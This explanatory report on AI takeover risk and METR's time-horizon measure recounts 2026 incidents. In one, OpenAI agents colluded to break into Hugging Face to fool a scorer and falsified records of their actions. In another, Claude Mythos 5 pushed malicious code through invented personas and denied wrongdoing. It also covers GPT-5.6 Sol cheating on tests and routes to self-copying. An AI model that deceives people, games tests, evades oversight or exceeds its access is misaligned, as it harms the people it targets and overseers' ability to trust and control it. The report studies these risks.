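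METR says the exercise was a pilot and was not designed to hold companies to account. Until a company approved its private information for publication, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its findings. Any bias from these arrangements probably made the companies look safer than they were. That gives little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, but somewhat more reason to doubt that robust ones were out of reach.

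### The Hugging Face break-in

Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

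In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages on a system they all used for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

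The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had reached it, so they began large joint projects to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

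Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. One agent handed its notes to a successor that had a larger budget and went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. When one agent found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds dropped other work to exploit it. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

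This is the best evidence so far on the fourth requirement, and it shows that AI agents can conspire without a leader who plans it in advance. The agents were also less formidable than their numbers suggest. They duplicated work, clashed over shared tools and made confident predictions from very little data. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

The conditions again made the attack easier than usual. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI also had a warning, because agents had been leaving each other messages on the same system in June and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the system and erased the messages, but it restarted the experiments on 7 July, and new agents had built another message board by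 the following evening.

The investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI set its scope and could redact private information, and a reader quoted with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had got credit for an independent inquiry on very restrictive terms. The researchers had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. The agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers found mistakes in these agents' work but no lies, and say they might have missed some. The basic facts of the attack are secure because they rest on several kinds of evidence, but statements about how many agents had a particular motive are less secure.

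### Copying, paying and surviving

An AI model that can break into other people's computers may still be unable to run on them. A large model is an enormous file that needs specialised chips, so to run independently it would have to get its file out of the company, find enough suitable machines, and either keep paying for them or keep its theft hidden. *RepliBench*, a 2025 study by AISI, broke this down into 86 tasks. The models of the time could rent cloud computers and could copy a model's file when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

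Agents have since become better at some of this. In an AISI test in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet services and got past four of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a computer that someone else had rented and ran programs on it. But the models themselves still ran on OpenAI's machines, so they depended on the company they were deceiving. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

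Copying matters to a takeover mainly because it makes a system harder to remove. If people searching for a rogue deployment have a 1 percent chance of finding it on any given day, it has only about a 2.6 percent chance of lasting a year. With ten copies in different places, each equally hard to find, the chance that at least one lasts the year rises to about 23 percent. This assumes that finding one copy doesn't help people find the others, which overstates the AI's chances, since the first discovery would set off a much more determined search.

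None of the agents in the 2026 incidents lasted close to a year. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the attack faded. Investigators could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of these noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to come back, apparently without realising that anyone had acted against them. AISI ended its July incident within about an hour of a security alert.

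People may not always be able to stop such agents so easily. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July, a period that the outside investigators did not cover. Some agents had also learned to falsify records of their actions. The investigators found this in about 7 percent of the records they examined, mostly as small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and they could not rule out better-hidden cases. An agent that put the same effort into deceiving people would be harder to catch. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. This conclusion concerns the agents' opportunities to get out as much as their ability to do so. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and several readers of accounts of the Hugging Face attack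 asked why OpenAI had not done the same.

### What the agents were pursuing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, whereas Skynet fights for its survival. An agent that breaks rules to get a score has no obvious reason to keep breaking them once it has the score, but an agent that sought power for its own sake would keep seeking more. Researchers infer what an agent is pursuing from its actions and its written reasoning, which are both imperfect evidence.

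Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts. None of the categories was power for its own sake, but 66 attackers also mentioned getting shared equipment or passwords that might be useful later. This looks like the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described, though on a small scale and over a few days. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

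Twenty-one of the 100 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. Score-seeking explains this less well, since an agent that sacrifices its own task gains no score. It might simply reflect training, as one OpenAI researcher noted that the models had learned to collaborate in some situations. It is also the part of the incident that most resembles a shared cause, which a group could keep pursuing after any one agent stopped. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped because of it. The LessWrong version of the report mentions one that called the attack malicious and declined to take part.

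Later the same month, AISI found that an agent had deceived a real person during a test of whether seven models could retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI ran 122 attempts, deliberately leaving internet access on, with the models' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 attempts, Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. When another user objected, the model denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had never before seen an AI system deceive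 a real person so severely without prompting.

Mythos 5 was still trying to complete its assigned task. It had concluded that the people were part of the simulation. That would be an innocent mistake if it had good reasons, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and found that its reasons were often invalid. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. In four earlier incidents, Claude models had reached the real internet during hacking tests after being told that they had no connection. Anthropic attributed these incidents to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

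Reassuringly, none of the incidents involved an agent seeking lasting control over people. But the agents' lack of restraint is worrying, because the same recklessness could do far more damage if someone gave an agent a task large enough that controlling a company's computers would help. The likelihood of such damage depends on how well developers can train their models to show restraint.

There is some evidence that fiction about AI can affect how real systems behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories in which AI systems behaved well, and both improved the models' conduct. This gives stories like *The Terminator* a more direct connection to the risk than they have as forecasts. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut its own misconduct in one set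 of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on similar cases improved its score on that set too, but made no difference in separate audits. The experiments do not show how far these improvements would hold in a much more capable model working on its own for weeks.

### Power in the physical world

The sixth requirement has the least evidence behind it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to break into AISI's simulated industrial control network, the kind of network that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. The model succeeded in three of ten tries. An AI that could do this to real plants might cut off electricity or water, but governing the country afterwards would be much harder.

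In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research organisation RAND examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, a manufactured disease and deliberately overheating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They could not rule out extinction by AI, but concluded that it would be extremely difficult to bring about. The world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI could fire all of them. A disease would have to reach people scattered across the world, and would probably leave some for the AI to hunt down. Making enough of the greenhouse gases would take industrial production on a huge scale, which people would have time to notice.

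They identified four things an AI would need in any of these cases. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control over important physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and survive without people to maintain its machines. The last is a serious obstacle because today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. An AI that started Skynet's nuclear war would destroy the equipment that kept it running.

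Takeover requires less killing than extinction but more lasting control. An AI could leave people alive and rely on their work, as human rulers do, by paying, threatening or deceiving them. RAND's analysis is therefore strong evidence against a sudden robot war but much weaker evidence against a gradual takeover in which people keep running the power stations. Both extinction and takeover would require an AI to deceive people for a long time.

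In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the power that Skynet uses to start the war in *Terminator 2*. After Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in neither country's written statement.

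These commitments make Skynet's direct route less likely, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a country is keeping them. They also cover only who makes the decision, and that person may decide badly if the information is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a missile attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Someone in his position today might also have an AI system's analysis of the warning. A system that could influence what people believed about an attack could affect the outcome without having permission to launch anything.

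### Reassurance and alarm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most authoritative assessment, concludes that today's systems cannot bring about a loss of control. According to Axios, they would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also said in August that current capabilities were insufficient, and that the evidence was about particular component abilities. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model as of November, posed a low risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour.

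The incidents also fit this view. In each one, a company or institute had removed safeguards, left a connection open or set up the test incorrectly, and people regained control within days at most. The incidents are therefore evidence about the safeguards as well as about the AI systems.

However, the February judgements are out of date in at least one respect. By December, AI systems had largely overcome the weaknesses that kept them from carrying out long attacks, at least on networks that no one was defending. The Singapore statement adds little independent support, because it cites the February report for its conclusion. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* also reports that AISI thinks models that anyone can download may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. Nobody could withdraw such a model once people had copied it.

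Low risk ratings depend on tests, which are becoming harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or a greater tendency to notice that the situation is a test. If models behave better because they notice the test, they might behave worse when they believe the situation is real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder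 to predict. The low rating is therefore some evidence of low risk, but weaker evidence than it would be for a model that could not tell tests from real use.

In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives two main reasons: training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some sources said the systems had at times been impossible to control in tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Others thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might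 hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Outsiders can't check these accounts, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But these employees have evidence that nobody else has about models stronger than any in the published tests. Their reports are a reason to be less confident that the gap between current systems and dangerous ones is as wide as public evidence suggests, though they don't show that the gap has closed.

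Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, gave the most alarming assessment by someone who had seen the records. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She had in mind the number of agents, their cooperation, their deceptiveness and the scale of what they attempted. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They could recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gradually gain control of the company as it handed more work to AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

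"Halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance, and the remaining half includes the hardest steps. The agents would have to deceive people for months, whereas the July agents mostly ignored them, and the company would have to keep handing over work without noticing. One reader listed seven ways an AI might seize power, from persuasion to nuclear threats, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Cotra made a narrower prediction for that period, that by about the end of February 2027 the best agents would probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. In March 2026, METR had found that the best agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, and it tentatively planned to repeat its assessment late that year.

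## How is AI autonomy measured?

The best-known measure of AI autonomy is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that METR expects an AI agent to complete half the time. By spring 2026 it had risen from seconds to at least 16 hours, and METR had too few hard tasks to measure anything higher. The best models still do much worse at everyday office and research work than their time horizons suggest. This is somewhat reassuring about takeover, but parts of a takeover attempt look more like METR's tasks than like office work.

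### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the average time of the people who complete it, calculated as a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

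Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half. This is a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, plotted against the logarithm of human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

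Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50 percent at two-hour tasks and 20 percent at eight-hour tasks. The curve 1 / (1 + t/2), where t is the task length in hours, fits these results exactly. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is two hours, and its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes. For a one-hour task, the curve predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 67 percent.

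A real curve can be much flatter than this one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model, released in November 2025, a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks close to its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

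A 12-hour time horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the agent takes. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent breaking into the Zero Energy network was the model's own running time, so it can't be compared with a time horizon. An agent also can't reach a long horizon by repeating short work, since METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

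### From seconds to the top of the scale

When METR introduced the measure, it found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives some of the steps: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The chart of these figures became so influential that AI companies tried to outdo one another's scores, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

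Growth has since sped up. In early 2026 METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for one that doubles every seven months.

Some of the apparent speed came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, mostly the same models gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made growth between them look faster. But growth since 2024 was also faster on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days, so the acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

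Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The intervals are wide because these models rarely failed, and METR needs failures to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR guessed most of the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them.

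METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The measure could still show that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but hardly by how much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that in early October METR's public page of time horizons had not changed since METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May.

### When the agent cheats

OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol to test in June 2026. A higher ceiling would not have been enough to measure this model, because METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

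The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

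None of the three ways to score an attempt in which a model cheated is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model.

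METR regarded none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgement was sensible, but this method would make it hard to spot a model that had jumped ahead of the trend, and METR had meant its test to reveal such jumps.

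OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says these reviewers were checking for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions. It found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because misconduct this easy to see suggested OpenAI would also detect more serious kinds. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate in a future test will therefore be hard to interpret unless outsiders can see how the company trained and monitored the model.

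### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's response to these problems. The update covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D). It still uses the time horizon as a measure but adds two kinds of task. Some would take people far longer than the original tasks, so longer time horizons can be measured. Others are more open-ended and depend on judgement, which addresses the complaint that METR tested only neat problems with answers a computer could check.

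Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models were asked to design new tests of AI ability, METR's researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

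The test-design result matters because deciding what to measure is a large part of AI research, and a company can't hand over all its research to agents that are bad at it. The standard is also demanding, since professional designers of such tests set it and judge whether it is met. A score of zero doesn't show whether the models came close to meeting it.

The way companies train models may explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success quickly, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these too mainly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check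 may not have seen the same speed-up. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but he thought a fuller understanding would need much more research.

Longer tasks are also harder to time. Before the update, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. It estimated how long the others would take people, because paying several experts to spend days on each task is slow and expensive. A test with longer tasks will probably rely more on such estimates.

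### Tidy tasks and few people

*Against the METR graph*, a critique by Witkin published in Transformer, argues that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer has to be able to score them, so they leave little room for value judgements. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few require the agent to be careful with a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake severely. Witkin took this list from METR's own paper and credits METR with being open about it. He is harsher about the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

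METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also says its measurements of how long tasks take humans are probably too high for ordinary work, because the people it hires start each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer than for someone who knows the project well. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed greatly.

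These faults affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be right. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. That is a real possibility, because METR measured most of the short times and estimated most of the long ones. Witkin's objections are therefore strong against the claim that Opus 4.6 could do 12 hours of a programmer's work, but much weaker against the claim that AI agents are rapidly getting better at self-contained programming tasks.

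Another objection to the 50 percent standard is that few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. Extending the existing curve to 99 percent doesn't work either. For Opus 4.5, it would give a horizon of about seven seconds, yet METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that even earlier models almost never failed at short tasks. Little is known about how reliable agents are when failure must be rare.

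### A scale without equal units

Gregory Lewis raises an objection in *General capability* (2026) that would apply even if METR's tasks and human times were perfect. He argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal units. On the Celsius scale, by comparison, a rise of one degree is the same increase in temperature at any point. Without such a scale for AI, he says, nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially, that progress has stalled or that a new model is a big leap.

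METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and equal increases in time may not represent equal gains in ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might require much better planning, while going from 16 hours to 32 might require only more of the same, or the reverse could be true. A steady doubling on METR's chart could therefore hide an improvement in ability that was speeding up or slowing down. The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the rate of progress since 2023 rose by about 20 percent, though the models it measured had hardly changed.

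The time horizon is still useful despite Lewis's argument. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a week-long programming job can use it without knowing how much ability each extra hour represents. The objection is strongest against claims about the size of a jump, including Cotra's impression that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to a takeover. It also matters for forecasts that extend the trend to a date, because the next doubling may not be as easy as the last.

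### Tests on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at work normally done by staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent of those that involved launching it, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

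METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The last two rows of the table come from fitting that formula's curve to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as if they took about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Approximate 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
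| Approximate 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, which is faster than METR's original trend but slower than its recent one. The 80 percent horizon barely changed. The curve is rough because it rests on only two success rates, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. Researchers may also have changed the tasks as they learned what to give their agents. Still, the calculation suggests that agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

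In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure for October. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks would put this 80 percent horizon 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

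Part of the gap comes from comparing different people. METR times skilled newcomers, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and may do the same job up to ten times faster. A job that takes a newcomer 160 minutes might therefore count as a 16-minute job at OpenAI. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Real work is also untidy, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Instructions are often unclear, and it takes judgement to know when the work is good enough.

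In November, Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by giving six models real tasks from its own work and judging them by the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them met it, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of overall AI ability. This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't make a model a substitute for an employee, at least at a research organisation. It is weaker evidence about how useful the models are, because work that falls short of that standard can still save a colleague several hours.

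METR has also tried a measure based on money, the expenditure horizon, which avoids labeling each attempt a success or failure. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice below that budget and the person above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in July 2026, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made it 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 to speed up the training by each further 1 percent, though it called this estimate very uncertain.

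Each agent could spend up to $10,000, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. These models are older than the ones Epoch tested, but the result fits a pattern METR had seen before: agents are quick and cheap on small problems and fall behind people as problems get harder and budgets grow.

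### What the workplace gap means for dangerous autonomy

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts and, within weeks of that result, failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The difference between the two kinds of work helps explain the contrast. Someone who breaks into a computer knows at once whether it has worked, and nobody was watching for failed attempts on Zero Energy. Writing a research report requires working out what its readers need, and the writer may learn only much later that it missed the point.

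An agent trying to take over would have to do some tasks that resemble METR's and others that are more like office work. Breaking into systems and copying itself to other machines are like METR's tasks because they have a clear test of success. Deceiving people for months, staying hidden from investigators and getting people to run power stations are closer to office work and can't be scored automatically. The gap between benchmark and workplace performance is therefore good reason to doubt that current agents could carry out a whole takeover, but little reason to doubt that they could carry out the technical parts.

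Unreliability also matters more in some parts of an attempt than in others. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time would complete twenty essential steps in a row only about 1 percent of the time. But an agent that succeeds only 20 percent of the time, and can try twenty times without anyone noticing, would succeed at least once about 99 percent of the time. Both figures assume that each outcome is independent of the others. The 50 percent horizon may therefore be too strict a measure for an attacker who can retry freely, while an 80 percent horizon is too generous for one who has to stay hidden. Companies can influence which case applies, because with good monitoring a failed attempt alerts them.

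A further limitation is that METR measures how well a single agent does on a task that is hard to divide among several. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got much further as a group than any one of them probably could have alone. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Twelve days later, agents at OpenAI, a few of them running on Sol, began leaving one another the messages that led to the attack. METR could not have predicted this cooperation from a time horizon, whether it was 11 hours or 270.

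## How do forecasters turn trends into dates?

Most forecasts of advanced AI now extend a measured trend to a threshold the forecaster has chosen. The resulting date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and opinions about that changed abruptly in late 2026. In August, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, gave even odds that AI could replace an AI company's human researchers before 2029. By November, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027. The main reason was an outside assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

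### Brains and track records

Early forecasters had no long record of AI abilities to extend, so they relied on other evidence. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and when a developer could afford it. She compared the training to a human life, which takes about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32 if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second, and to evolution, which took perhaps 10⁴¹ operations across all the animals involved. Cotra spread her probability over these and several comparisons in between, then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to get a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The estimates from a human life and from evolution differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the weight she gave each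 one mattered more than most details of the projection.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used even less information about AI itself. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI, which he defined as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. Laplace's rule would have given the first year a 50 percent chance of success, which is absurd, so Davidson started from about 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance for the sixteen years to 2036 is about 4 percent. Counting attempts by growth in researchers and computing instead of by years helped raise his central estimate to 8 percent, because both had grown quickly. The method is a useful guard against excitement, but it ignores what AI systems can do, so its estimate would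 be the same whether the best model could barely write a sentence or could break into a well-defended network.

### Choosing a trend and a finish line

METR's time horizon later gave forecasters a trend in ability that they could extend, but the same data can support several futures. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster growth since 2024, describes three. In one, the horizon keeps doubling every three and a half months, in another it doubles every seven months as it used to, and in the third it returns to the slower pace by the end of 2026. METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours. Getting from there to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings, which is two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one.

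A forecaster also has to decide how far the trend must go to reach a given milestone. The AI Futures Project watches for what it calls an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Nobody knows what time horizon that requires. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thought a time horizon of three years would be enough. His colleague Eli Lifland thought it would take about 125 years, according to a discussion on the group's website. These requirements are more than five doublings apart, so even at the pace both men then assumed, the difference would move the date by about two and a half years.

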